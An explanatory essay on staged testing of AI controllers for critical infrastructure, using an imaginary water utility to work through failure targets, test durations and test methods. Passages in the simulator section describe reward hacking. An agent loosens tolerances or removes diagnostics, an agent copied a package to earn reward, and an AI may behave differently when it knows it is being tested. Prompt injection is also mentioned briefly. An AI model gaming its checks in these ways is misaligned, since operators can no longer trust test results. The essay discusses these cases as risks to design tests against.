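# Staged testing of AI before it is given control of critical infrastructure, and whether developers would skip it

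## What staged testing means and who decides

Staged testing gives an AI system control of essential equipment a little at a time. Engineers try the system first where it can do no harm, then in more realistic settings and with more power to act. Between stages, somebody decides whether the evidence is good enough to continue. This decision point, called a gate, has criteria written before the test began and a named person who can refuse.

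Suppose a water utility has 40 pumping stations that lift treated water into reservoirs on high ground, from which it runs down to homes, hospitals and fire hydrants. At each station, a small industrial computer starts and stops the pumps according to the reservoir's water level. Staff in a control room watch all 40 stations and step in when something looks wrong. A software company offers the utility an AI that would set the pump speeds and valve positions itself, hour by hour, saving money by doing more of the pumping while electricity is cheap. But pressure that is too high can burst an old main, pressure that is too low can let dirty groundwater in through cracks, and a reservoir that runs dry leaves fire crews without water.

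The utility is imaginary, but the offer is close to what the industry now discusses. *GenAI and AgenticAI for Water Utilities* (Chandrasekeran, 2025), a paper for the International Water Association, describes AI agents that adjust pump schedules in real time based on forecast demand and electricity tariffs. Oliver Grievson, who chairs the steering committee of the association's digital water programme, is more cautious in his foreword. He had first come across such agents only months earlier, in a rudimentary form, and expected that making them work in a utility's operating environment would be far harder.

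*Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations* (2026), an announcement from the vendor Xylem Vue published by Informed Infrastructure, recommends starting with advisory systems and automating more as trust and organisational maturity grow. This is a sales pitch, and it falls short of staged testing, which requires someone to show at each gate that results meet a standard fixed beforehand. Trust can grow simply because nothing has gone wrong yet or because staff have got used to the system.

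### Critical infrastructure and the computers that run it

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger the public or the economy. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts 16 sectors, which NIST, the US standards institute, lists in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial systems. They include water, energy, transport, communications and financial services, as well as less obvious ones such as food and commercial facilities. Private companies own many of these systems, and the systems depend on one another. For example, pumping stations stop without electricity, and hospitals soon struggle without water.

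Operational technology, or OT, is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, such as the pumps in a pumping station. It is distinct from office IT, such as the utility's billing system. Someone can simply restart a billing system that misbehaves, but restarting a pump controller may interrupt the supply, so engineers plan outages days or weeks ahead. Office systems can also tolerate some delay, whereas a late command to a valve may be as bad as a wrong one. NIST ranks safety as the first priority in OT, followed by availability, with data confidentiality last. Office equipment lasts three to five years and OT commonly lasts 10 to 15, sometimes longer, so a new AI will usually have to work with controllers that were not designed for it.

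These differences already shape how engineers test. NIST calls exhaustive testing before deployment essential where a process has to keep running, and advises operators to introduce software changes piece by piece across a system. The utility's engineers would therefore find staged testing mostly familiar, but they would have to apply it to an AI whose behaviour they often cannot work out by reading its code.

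Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, a set of layers that runs from the machinery at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. The AI uses in the table come from guidance that CISA and Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with partner agencies in five other countries. The middle column applies the layers to the water utility.

| Purdue level | At the water utility | Example of AI use |
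|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Pumps, valves, pressure and flow sensors | Sensor readings supply the data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The industrial computer in each station | A small pre-trained model detects anomalies or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | The software and screens from which staff command the pumps | A model spots early signs of a failing pump and alerts staff |
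| 3: site-wide supervision | The store of past readings and the planning of operations | A model predicts when pumps need maintenance, or recommends actions to staff |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Purchasing, finance, long-term planning | Language models and agents improve office workflows and analyse data exported from the plant |

In this scheme, predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which produce text or commands from ordinary-language instructions, at levels 4 and 5. The AI offered to the utility may not fit this pattern, because if it relies on a large language model, it will probably run on a vendor's servers, in the business part of the network or outside the network altogether, while its commands have to reach the controllers at level 1. NIST advises firewall rules that stop level 4 devices from communicating directly with levels 2, 1 and 0.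 CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise prefer designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI persistent access back in. A one-way flow is enough for an AI that only monitors or advises. If the AI is to act, the utility must open a path into the OT network and test that path as well as the AI.

### How much the AI may do

An AI's authority is what the operator allows it to do, regardless of where in the network it runs. Five levels of authority describe most arrangements, and the example of a single pump illustrates how they differ.

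- Read only: the AI receives the pump's speed, flow and power readings and can send nothing back.
- Advise: the AI recommends slowing the pump to 80 per cent at two in the morning. A member of staff who agrees enters the new speed by hand.
- Act after human approval: the AI prepares the command, and the command goes to the pump when a member of staff presses a button.
- Act alone within limits: the AI changes the speed without asking, but only between, say, 60 and 90 per cent. The conventional controller refuses anything outside that range.
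- Act alone across the whole system: the AI plans and sets the speeds and valve positions at all 40 stations together, and nobody approves the individual commands.

The largest step is from acting after approval to acting alone, because no person then checks a command before it reaches the pump. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice. Some vendors also urge caution. David Torres, the AI product manager at Xylem Vue, told Water Today that utilities should not fully delegate every decision to such systems.

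The ladder is a simplified version of an older, finer scale from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which was intended as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The scale has ten steps and is applied separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can therefore be highly automated in analysis but hardly at all in action, which a single ladder cannot show. In practice, an operator grants authority separately for each command and site. The utility, for example, might let the AI change pump speeds on its own at three stations while requiring human approval for every valve operation.

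What the AI is permitted to do also differs from what happens in practice. Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. If the AI has been right 500 times in a row, the member of staff who approves its commands may be approving them without reading them, so that the AI is in effect acting alone. How soon this happens is hard to forecast. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation in complex process control, report that human factors models have been of little use in predicting performance there, and they accept that the models behind such scales may not describe how operators behave. The levels are still useful for recording what the AI is allowed to do, but the utility has to test with its own staff whether a human check works at a given level.

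### Developer, vendor and operator

The offer involves three parties. The developer builds the AI model, the vendor builds a product for water utilities around that model, and the operator, here the utility, runs the pumps and grants the AI its authority. In practice, one firm may be both developer and vendor, some operators build their own systems, and contractors often connect everything. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to agree explicitly with all of these parties on who is responsible for what.

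The developer can measure, over thousands of tasks, how well the model reasons, how often it makes things up and how it responds to malicious instructions, but has probably never seen a drawing of the utility's pipes. The vendor can connect the model to a simulated water network and to the makes of controller its customers use, and can check that the finished product blocks the commands it should. The operator has the real plant, with decades of alterations, a sensor that reads slightly high and two people on duty at night, so only the operator can run the AI on the plant's live data without carrying out its commands, or find out whether the staff can still work the pumps by hand.

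A model can therefore pass every test its developer sets and still be untested for the plant. Suppose the model answers questions about hydraulics very well and the vendor's simulation shows no faults. Neither the developer nor the vendor knows that at one of the 40 stations, a worn check valve, which should stop water from flowing backwards, closes late. When the AI slows the pump quickly to save power, the water reverses, the valve slams shut and a surge of pressure travels down the main.

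Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in general terms in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. They argue that an AI's trustworthiness cannot be a property of the model alone, and that engineers have to judge it against the safety, timing and reliability requirements of a particular field. They surveyed work on power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks, and found discrepancies between what researchers validate on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and what real operation requires. Because they surveyed published research, their paper is better evidence of what researchers have measured than of how often such systems fail in service.

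The operator's tests depend on what the other two parties disclose. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that require vendors to explain the AI features in their products, report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and let the operator switch those features off. These terms matter even to operators that did not set out to buy AI, because some vendors now build it into their equipment, for instance to predict a power grid's frequency. For software updates in general, NIST wants both the vendor and the end user to test before anyone installs them. But a model that runs on a remote server can change without anyone installing anything at the utility, so the contract would have to fix the version and require notice of a new one.

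In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note for NIST, Sheh and Stanley (2026) propose a profile for critical infrastructure that would help operators tell developers and suppliers what they need from an AI. In April 2026 the profile was still a plan with an invitation to contribute, so the utility in the example would have to write its own requirements.

The operator decides at each gate whether the AI advances to the next stage. The operator is responsible for the water supply, and only the operator can compare the AI's results with the condition of its plant. The developer and the vendor supply evidence, but the vendor also has a financial interest in the sale.

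### Three kinds of controller

What the utility has to test depends heavily on how the product works, and products advertised as "AI" can work in very different ways.

A conventional controller follows rules that an engineer wrote, such as starting a second pump when the reservoir falls below a set level. The same readings always produce the same command. An engineer can check each rule, try values on either side of each threshold, and see what happens when a sensor fails. The utility's stations already use controllers like this, and they are the natural fallback when someone switches the AI off or the AI goes outside its limits.

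A narrow machine-learning controller learns its behaviour from data. It might learn from five years of readings how water demand follows the weather, then set pump speeds to match. No engineer wrote its rules, and reading them is little help, but its task, inputs and outputs are fixed. Testers can hold back some of the data from training and measure how far the controller's choices go wrong on days it hasn't seen. The days that matter most are rare, such as when a main bursts during a heatwave, and the records contain few of them. The controller can also become less accurate as the plant changes, a problem known as model drift, so a good test result in spring may not hold the following winter.

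An agent built on a large language model works in a loop. As Al-Refai and colleagues describe it, the agent takes in the state of its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts through software tools, updates its memory and starts again. According to a trade-press column in Water Online (2026), agents appeal to utilities because they can reason across operations, maintenance and energy markets, whereas older automation optimises one process at a time. This breadth also makes them harder to test. Errors can build up from one round to the next, so testers have to follow whole sequences of actions, not just single answers. Engineers usually build some randomness into language models, so one successful run of a scenario is weak evidence that the next will succeed. The agent may also read maintenance notes and emails, where an attacker could hide an instruction, a technique called prompt injection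 that a test confined to pumps would miss.

On present evidence, CISA and ASD's ACSC judge that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. They also suggest asking, before any purchase, whether an established technology would do the job. It might for the 40 stations, because scheduling pumps around electricity prices is a well-defined problem, and a narrow controller could capture much of the saving with far less testing. The different kinds of system can also work together. An agent could propose a plan, a narrow model could forecast demand, and the conventional controller could retain final control of pressure. The utility would then have to test each part and the combination, but a mistake by the agent would have to get past a controller whose rules an engineer can read.

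The remaining questions are how the utility would carry out the testing and whether developers and operators would go through with it. The first includes how safe the AI has to be, how much evidence is needed to show that, and in what order to collect it. On the second, the agencies' guidance is voluntary, so the utility could sign the contract and skip to the last level, though the psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that nobody competent would hand over control to an untested AI.

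## Setting a failure target and the amount of testing it demands

Before testing, the utility has to decide which of the AI's commands would be dangerous and how many it could tolerate. A command is dangerous if it would cause harm unless stopped. It counts even when a safety device or an alert member of staff catches it, because the next one might not be caught.

### From hazards to a tolerable rate

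Engineers often look for hazards with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). The International Electrotechnical Commission describes the method in part 7 of IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic safety systems (IEC, 2000). A team whose expertise covers the whole plant goes through the design piece by piece, using guide words such as "none", "more of", "less of" and "other than" to identify possible deviations. For each deviation that could really happen, the team asks what would cause it, what would follow and whether preventing it is worth the expense.

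At the utility, the team would apply the guide words to the AI's commands. "More" pump speed could burst a main, and "none" could empty a reservoir. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs also lists words for timing, such as "early" and "late", which matter because a correct command can do damage if it is sent at the wrong time. IEC warns that HAZOP was developed in the process industry and is difficult to apply to software without changes. The team can use it to work out what a bad command would do to the pipes, but not why the AI might send one.

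The team then asks how severe each harm is, how fast it arrives and whether anyone can reverse it. The times in this table are illustrative.

| Dangerous command | Possible harm | Time before the harm | Can staff reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a pump against a closed valve | An old main bursts | Seconds to minutes | Yes, with days of repairs |
| Leave the pumps off all night | A reservoir runs dry and fire crews have no water | Hours | Yes, unless there is a fire first |
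| Let the pressure drop in a cracked main | Dirty groundwater gets into the supply | Minutes | No, once people have drunk it |

Staff count as protection only if a failure is slow enough for them to respond. Two people on night duty can notice a reservoir that has been falling for three hours, but they can't stop a pressure surge. How rare a failure has to be depends on how severe and how reversible its effects are. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the general standard, defines tolerable risk by what society currently accepts (IEC, 2003), so engineers can't calculate it from the drawings.

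Suppose the utility settles on one burst main caused by a bad command every 30 years or so, across the whole network. Its 40 stations run for about 350,000 station-hours a year (a station-hour is one station running for one hour), so this is roughly one burst in 10 million station-hours, or 10⁻⁷ per station-hour. Each station also has a pressure trip, a simple device that stops the pump when the pressure gets too high. If the trip fails one time in 100, only one dangerous command in 100 bursts a main:

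tolerable rate of dangerous commands = tolerable rate of harm ÷ chance that the protection fails = 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per station-hour

The AI may therefore issue at most one dangerous command per 100,000 station-hours, or about 3.5 a year across the 40 stations. That limit would be too lax without the trip. The utility has to repeat the calculation for every hazard on its list. Where no safeguard would stop a dangerous command from causing harm, as may be the case with dirty groundwater, it may be easier not to let the AI issue the command than to prove that it can do so safely.

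The IEC grades safety functions, such as the trip, into four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 means fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, and level 4 means fewer than 10⁻⁸. An ordinary control system has no level, and IEC 61511 doesn't let an engineer assume that it makes dangerous demands on its protection less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour unless its builders followed the standard. The target for the AI is therefore 10⁻⁵ an hour, the lowest rate the standard lets an engineer assume for an ordinary controller.

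### How long a clean test must last

Suppose dangerous commands arrive at random, at an average rate of r per hour. If a test of T hours is divided into n short slices, the chance of a dangerous command in any one slice is about rT/n. The chance that no slice contains one is therefore about (1 − rT/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rT) as the slices get shorter.

An AI whose true rate is exactly r will therefore get through the test without a failure with probability e^(−rT), and a worse AI has a smaller chance. To show with confidence C that the rate is below r, the utility needs a test long enough to cut the chance of this lucky pass to 1 − C:

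e^(−rT) = 1 − C, so T = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so T is about 3/r. The 95 per cent describes the test, not the AI. If 20 AIs all had failure rates exactly at the limit, about one would pass.

If r is 10⁻⁵, the utility needs about 300,000 station-hours without a dangerous command. This would take 34 years at one station or about 312 days at 40. The table gives the same calculation for each safety integrity level, using the highest failure rate that the level allows.

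| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean station-hours needed at 95% | Time at 40 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 312 days |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 8.5 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 85 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 855 years |

If the AI issues one dangerous command during the test, the utility needs more hours to reach 95 per cent confidence. The chance of seeing at most one such command is e^(−rT)(1 + rT), which falls to 5 per cent when rT reaches 4.74. The test then takes about 474,000 station-hours, or 494 days at 40 stations.

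The utility should choose between the two tests before it starts. If it plans to stop after 312 clean days but carry on to 494 after a single failure, an AI at the limit gets a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. The longer test also assumes that nobody repairs the AI after the failure, though any vendor would want to. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long run without failures seems able to rule this out.

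Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they did no worse. That would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to compare injury rates.

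The amount of testing also depends on the confidence level required. Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components. At that level, the utility's 312 days would fall to 72, but an AI whose failure rate was right at the limit would pass half the time.

A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a fleet of that size is no longer a test before release. The utility has the same problem on a smaller scale. It can finish testing in 312 days only by running the AI at all 40 stations, and a cautious trial at three would take more than 11 years.

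### What a clean record can miss

The figure of 312 days assumes that the 40 stations are independent trials, which would be reasonable for 40 pumps that wear out separately. But one model runs all the stations, so a corrupt electricity-price file or a clock change could trigger the same mistake everywhere at once. For a fault of this kind, 40 stations running in the same hour count as one trial, and the test provides about 7,500 hours of evidence, not 300,000. At 95 per cent confidence, that rules out only rates above about 3.5 such events a year, and each event could hit all 40 stations. Lowering that limit to 10⁻⁵ an hour would take 34 years, however many stations took part. Pooling the hours also hides local faults, because no amount of testing at 39 stations would reveal the worn check valve at the fortieth.

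Rare conditions are a separate problem because, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, test results predict reliability in service only if the test inputs are statistically representative of real use. A flood that comes once in 20 years has about a 4 per cent chance of arriving during a 312-day test. The AI could also fail in every such flood and still meet its target. If it sent one dangerous command to every station each time, the average over 20 years would be only 5.7 dangerous commands per million station-hours.

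The utility therefore needs a separate requirement for floods, droughts and power cuts, or it can stop the AI from operating during them. Al-Refai and colleagues describe the automotive safety practice of defining the conditions a system is designed for, detecting when it has left them and switching to a safe fallback. With this approach, the utility doesn't have to show that the AI is safe in floods, provided that something detects the flood in time and the staff can still run the pumps.

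The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, defended Kalra and Paddock's reasoning on the condition that neither the system nor the way it is used changes. When the vendor replaces the model, the hours the utility has already collected are evidence only about the old version. If a new version arrived every 90 days, each would collect 86,400 station-hours, enough to show a failure rate below about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ but not below the target.

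For conventional software, the IEC recommends analysing what a change affects, then rechecking the changed module, all the affected modules or the whole system. A retrained language model has no obvious module to isolate, so the cautious choice is to recheck the whole system. Evidence from the old version still has some value, since a small update probably leaves much of the behaviour unchanged, but Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

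### The limits of testing for very high reliability

For the strictest targets, even a perfect test of an unchanging system would take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a computer fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

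The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli also asked whether finding and fixing bugs could shorten the testing. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed six bugs. Extending the trend, they estimated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met the target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

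Littlewood and Strigini explain that the returns from testing diminish because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

They also calculated that, for someone who knows nothing else about a system, t hours without a failure give an even chance of another t hours without one. If the utility had only its 300,000 station-hours without a dangerous command to go on, it should put the chance of one in the next 312 days at 50%. Anyone who wants to be much more confident needs good reasons from before the test. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at level 4, although another part of the standard acknowledges that very high reliability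 is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

The utility's own target of 10⁻⁵ failures an hour may still be achievable. It is in the middle of the range that Butler and Finelli class as moderate reliability, 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ an hour. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini object to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

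### Ways to need less testing

Without the pressure trip, the AI would have to meet the 10⁻⁷ target alone, and showing that it did would take 85 years of testing at 40 stations. The trip is much easier to test. According to Pepperl+Fuchs, a level 2 device that acts no more than once a year may fail dangerously in at most one of 100 demands. Engineers can trigger a simple device deliberately, and about 300 successful trips in a row would show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this requirement.

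But dividing by 100 works only if the trip and the AI fail independently. Suppose that one in ten of the AI's dangerous commands comes from a faulty pressure sensor that the trip also relies on. The trip would miss all of those commands, and mains would burst about 11 times as often as the utility had planned, or roughly once every two and a half years. IEC 61511 requires designers to look for such common causes and to keep an ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety system. An AI with permission to change the trip's settings would violate that separation requirement.

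A second AI that checks the first is a weaker form of protection. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini say one reason is that some inputs are hard, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Two language models trained on much the same text may well fail together too, so the utility shouldn't multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

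Simulation can supply the test hours. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure even very low failure rates in a system that makes decisions slowly, if those decisions can be run quickly in testing. The pump AI suits this approach because it makes one decision an hour. If each decision took ten seconds to compute, one computer could simulate 300,000 station-hours in about 35 days, and the testers could include as many floods as they wanted. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but they thought the main doubt was now about the test equipment and the method of judging whether answers were right. The simulated plant has to respond as the real one would, and a simulation in which all 40 check valves worked perfectly would make the AI look more reliable than it is. The AI must also behave in the simulation as it would on the real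 pumps, which is doubtful if it can tell the two apart.

The vendor may also cite earlier successes. If the same development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and the utility starts with no opinion of the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90 per cent. This is useful support, but it assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and a network with old mains and steep hills may be different. It also assumes that somebody measured the earlier successes, and a vendor may count a project as a success because the customer hasn't complained. Compliance with a standard is even weaker support. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree on what following its recommended practices shows about a finished system's reliability.

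A safety case brings this evidence together in a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, with each claim broken down into smaller claims that someone can check. At the utility, the main claim would be that the AI causes no more than one burst main in 30 years. The supporting claims would be that dangerous commands are rare enough, that the trip stops 99 in 100 of them, that the AI and the trip share no sensor, and that staff take over in a flood. A reviewer can then see that the claim about how rare dangerous commands are rests on a year of records, while the claim about staff may rest on one drill.

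The method assumes that the team has found all the important hazards and that the evidence for one claim does not depend on another in a way the team has overlooked. It also needs a reviewer who is willing to look for flaws, since a vendor can write a persuasive case for a poor product. Several pieces of moderate evidence do not add up to very strong evidence. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculated that a good track record followed by a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. Their later article recommends stating, as a probability, how confident one is in the argument itself, including its assumptions.

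If the case still falls short of the target, the utility can refuse the AI, accept it with less confidence than it wanted, or set a looser target for the first period of operation. Littlewood and Strigini allow for all three, but want whoever decides to treat the choice openly as one about acceptable risk, and not to claim that the technical evidence proves more than it can.

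## Testing away from the live system

The utility now needs to test whether the AI meets its target of at most one dangerous command per 100,000 station-hours, without risking the water supply. CISA and ASD's ACSC set out an order for such testing in their December 2025 guidance. Operators first try the AI on dedicated test equipment, where even a crude set-up is useful because they can rerun it quickly. They then move to more realistic systems, including real controllers, that are still out of service. The AI should enter production only after sufficient testing on these systems, and operators then test it further in production.

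The agencies leave each operator to decide how much testing is enough. In their worked example, an imaginary AI that predicts generator failures must cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. False alarms must be rare, but the agencies give no figure for how rare.

Five kinds of test come before production. The pass criteria in the table are ones that the utility might choose.

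| Test | What the AI receives | What testers measure | Pass criterion | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Written descriptions of a station | Dangerous, impossible or inconsistent commands | No dangerous command in 59 attempts at each of 300 situations | The model confuses units of pressure |
| Simulator | Readings from a simulated network that responds to its commands | Dangerous commands, reservoir levels, pressures | No dangerous command in 300,000 station-hours or in 300 floods | The AI saves money by leaving the reservoirs empty when the test ends |
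| Replay | Recorded readings from a past emergency | Dangerous commands, and how soon the AI alerts staff | No dangerous command, and an alert at least as early as staff noticed on the day | The AI takes a burst main for high demand |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Signals from real controllers connected to a simulated plant | Delays, refused commands, response to a lost connection | The controller refuses every command outside its limits and takes over within five seconds of a lost connection | The controller and the AI use different scales for pump speed |
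| Deliberate attack | False readings and planted instructions | Attacks that produce a dangerous command, and how soon staff notice | No dangerous command gets past the controller | The AI trusts a frozen level sensor |

### The model and the simulator

Testing the model alone is inexpensive and quickly eliminates bad candidates. Testers describe a pumping station in words and numbers, ask for a command and compare the answer with a range that an engineer worked out beforehand. Mistakes with units are worth testing for. A pressure of 6 bar can hold up a column of water about 61 metres high, so a model that reads the 6 as metres will treat the water main as almost empty and speed up the pumps.

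Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to repeat each question. A model that gives a dangerous answer in one of every 20 attempts will pass a single attempt 95 per cent of the time. Testers need 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. They should also leave out a reading that the model needs, to see whether it asks for the reading or makes one up. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats knowing when to stop as part of a system's maturity. It also warns that a fluent answer can violate the laws of physics, and that the numbers still have to be checked even if those laws are written into the model's instructions.

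Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model meets the target, because the 300 situations the engineers picked are not a representative sample of a year's pumping.

In a simulator, each command changes the AI's next readings, so small mistakes can build up. Some utilities have a digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep matched to a particular plant by feeding it the plant's measurements. Besides the 300,000 ordinary station-hours, the testers can simulate 300 floods. If the AI gives no dangerous command in any of them, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails in fewer than about one flood in 100. If real floods resemble the simulated ones and come every 20 years, that means less than about one failure in 2,000 years.

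Many failures in a simulator come from how the testers score the AI. If the score covers a single day, the cheapest plan ends with empty reservoirs, because the cost of refilling them falls on the next day. The testers can fix this by requiring the reservoirs to end the day as full as they began it.

The utility would struggle to compare its results with anyone else's. Researchers have used language models to write grid simulations from plain-language requests, plan the reconfiguration of distribution networks and check compliance with dispatch rules. Meng and colleagues, at the research institute of China Southern Power Grid, reviewed these studies but did not rank the systems, because the tasks, datasets and test cases differ too much. Al-Refai and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of the four fields they surveyed. A low error rate on one simulated grid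 is therefore weak evidence that an AI would perform well on another grid, and even weaker evidence that it would perform well on a water network.

### How a simulator misleads

A simulator may leave out some of the physics. Meng and colleagues give the example of a power-flow calculation, which finds a grid's steady voltages and flows for a given level of generation and demand. Determining whether the grid would recover from a disturbance requires a separate stability analysis. An AI could pass thousands of power-flow tests with a plan that would let a single fault black out the grid.

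The utility has the same problem if its simulator calculates one steady state per hour, since a pressure surge is over in seconds. Engineers can estimate the size of a surge with the Joukowsky equation:

pressure rise = density of water × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed

Suppose water is flowing backwards at half a metre a second when the worn check valve slams shut. Water has a density of 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre and the pressure wave travels at about 1,000 metres a second, so the pressure jumps by 500,000 pascals, or 5 bar. This jump would not appear in the hourly results.

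Simulated data is also too clean, because real sensors drift, freeze and drop out. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that good data is hard to collect from equipment spread over many sites, and that unusual, safety-related situations are hard to capture without the knowledge of people who run the plant. The utility's engineers could use maintenance records to add these sensor faults to the simulation as often as they occur in practice.

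A test makes the AI look better than it is if the simulated operator answers every alarm correctly within a minute. Suppose the AI checks each of the 40 stations once an hour and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of its checks, which is about ten false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once a week, staff get about 67 false alarms for every real one, and they may soon start silencing alarms without reading them. The utility can only find out whether this happens by having its own staff use the simulator, preferably on a night shift and with other work to do.

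The AI may also exploit the simulator's errors. Many hydraulic models assume that customers get all the water they want, however low the pressure. If developers train a controller in such a model and reward it for low costs, it can learn to let the pressure drop, because the simulator still shows customers getting water that real pipes would not deliver. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent with access to the simulator. If told to rescue a failed physics simulation, the agent could make the run finish by loosening the error tolerance or removing the diagnostic that revealed the fault.

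DeBardeleben's example is hypothetical, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. An agent had to recreate a software package. It exploited a flaw in the testing interface, copied the original package into its answer and received a high reward.

The AI should therefore have no access to the simulator's settings or to the scoring. The testers should keep a full record, including the settings and the failed runs, because a run can end with an acceptable score despite bad assumptions made during it. Running the same plans through a second simulator with different assumptions would expose some of the tricks, but not errors that both simulators share.

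### Recorded emergencies and real controllers

In replay, testers feed the AI the readings from a real day in order and record what it would have done. This avoids the problem of clean data because the readings include that day's faults. A burst main can at first look like the high demand of a hot afternoon, and an AI that confuses the two will pump harder into a broken pipe.

A recording only shows how the plant responded to the decisions people made at the time. If staff stopped a pump at ten past two and the AI would have kept it running, the later readings don't show what would have happened under the AI. The testers can judge the AI's command at that point and stop there, or continue from that point in the simulator. A language model may also have been trained on accounts of the event, especially if there was a public inquiry, so the testers should change the names and dates.

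Emergencies are also scarce. If the AI handles all 12 emergencies in the utility's records, the utility can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the AI would fail in fewer than 22 per cent of similar emergencies. Replay is therefore more useful for finding faults than for estimating how rare they are.

For a hardware-in-the-loop test, the utility takes a controller of the same make and age as those in the stations and connects it to a computer that imitates the pumps and sensors. The AI's commands pass through the same software, network equipment and wiring as in service. Testers time the commands, pull out cables and try to send speeds outside the permitted range. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that an AI may be too slow for the equipment it controls, and that older equipment often lacks standard data formats. A controller might read pump speed in tenths of a per cent, so if the AI sends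 80, meaning 80 per cent, the pump slows to 8 per cent. A simulator would miss this unless its builders knew the controller's scale.

Real controllers run in real time, so a single rig is far too slow to collect the station-hours the target requires. The agencies suggest using virtual controllers, which are software copies of real ones, for tests where the physical effects don't matter. The utility could run most of its tests on these and keep the rig for timing, wiring and safety devices. The 300 trials of the pressure trip would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

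### Deliberate attack

An attacker can create conditions that chance might never produce. In August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools to probe Siemens S7 industrial controllers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

One test at the utility would freeze the level reading of a reservoir, so that it seems full while it empties. The AI has the information to detect this:

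change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time ÷ surface area

A reservoir with a surface of 1,000 square metres falls by 10 centimetres an hour if 50 cubic metres flow in every hour and 150 flow out. After four hours, a level reading frozen at the start is 40 centimetres too high, and comparing it with the flow meter readings reveals the error. The testers can then falsify the flow readings as well, to find out how many sensors an attacker would have to control to hide the error.

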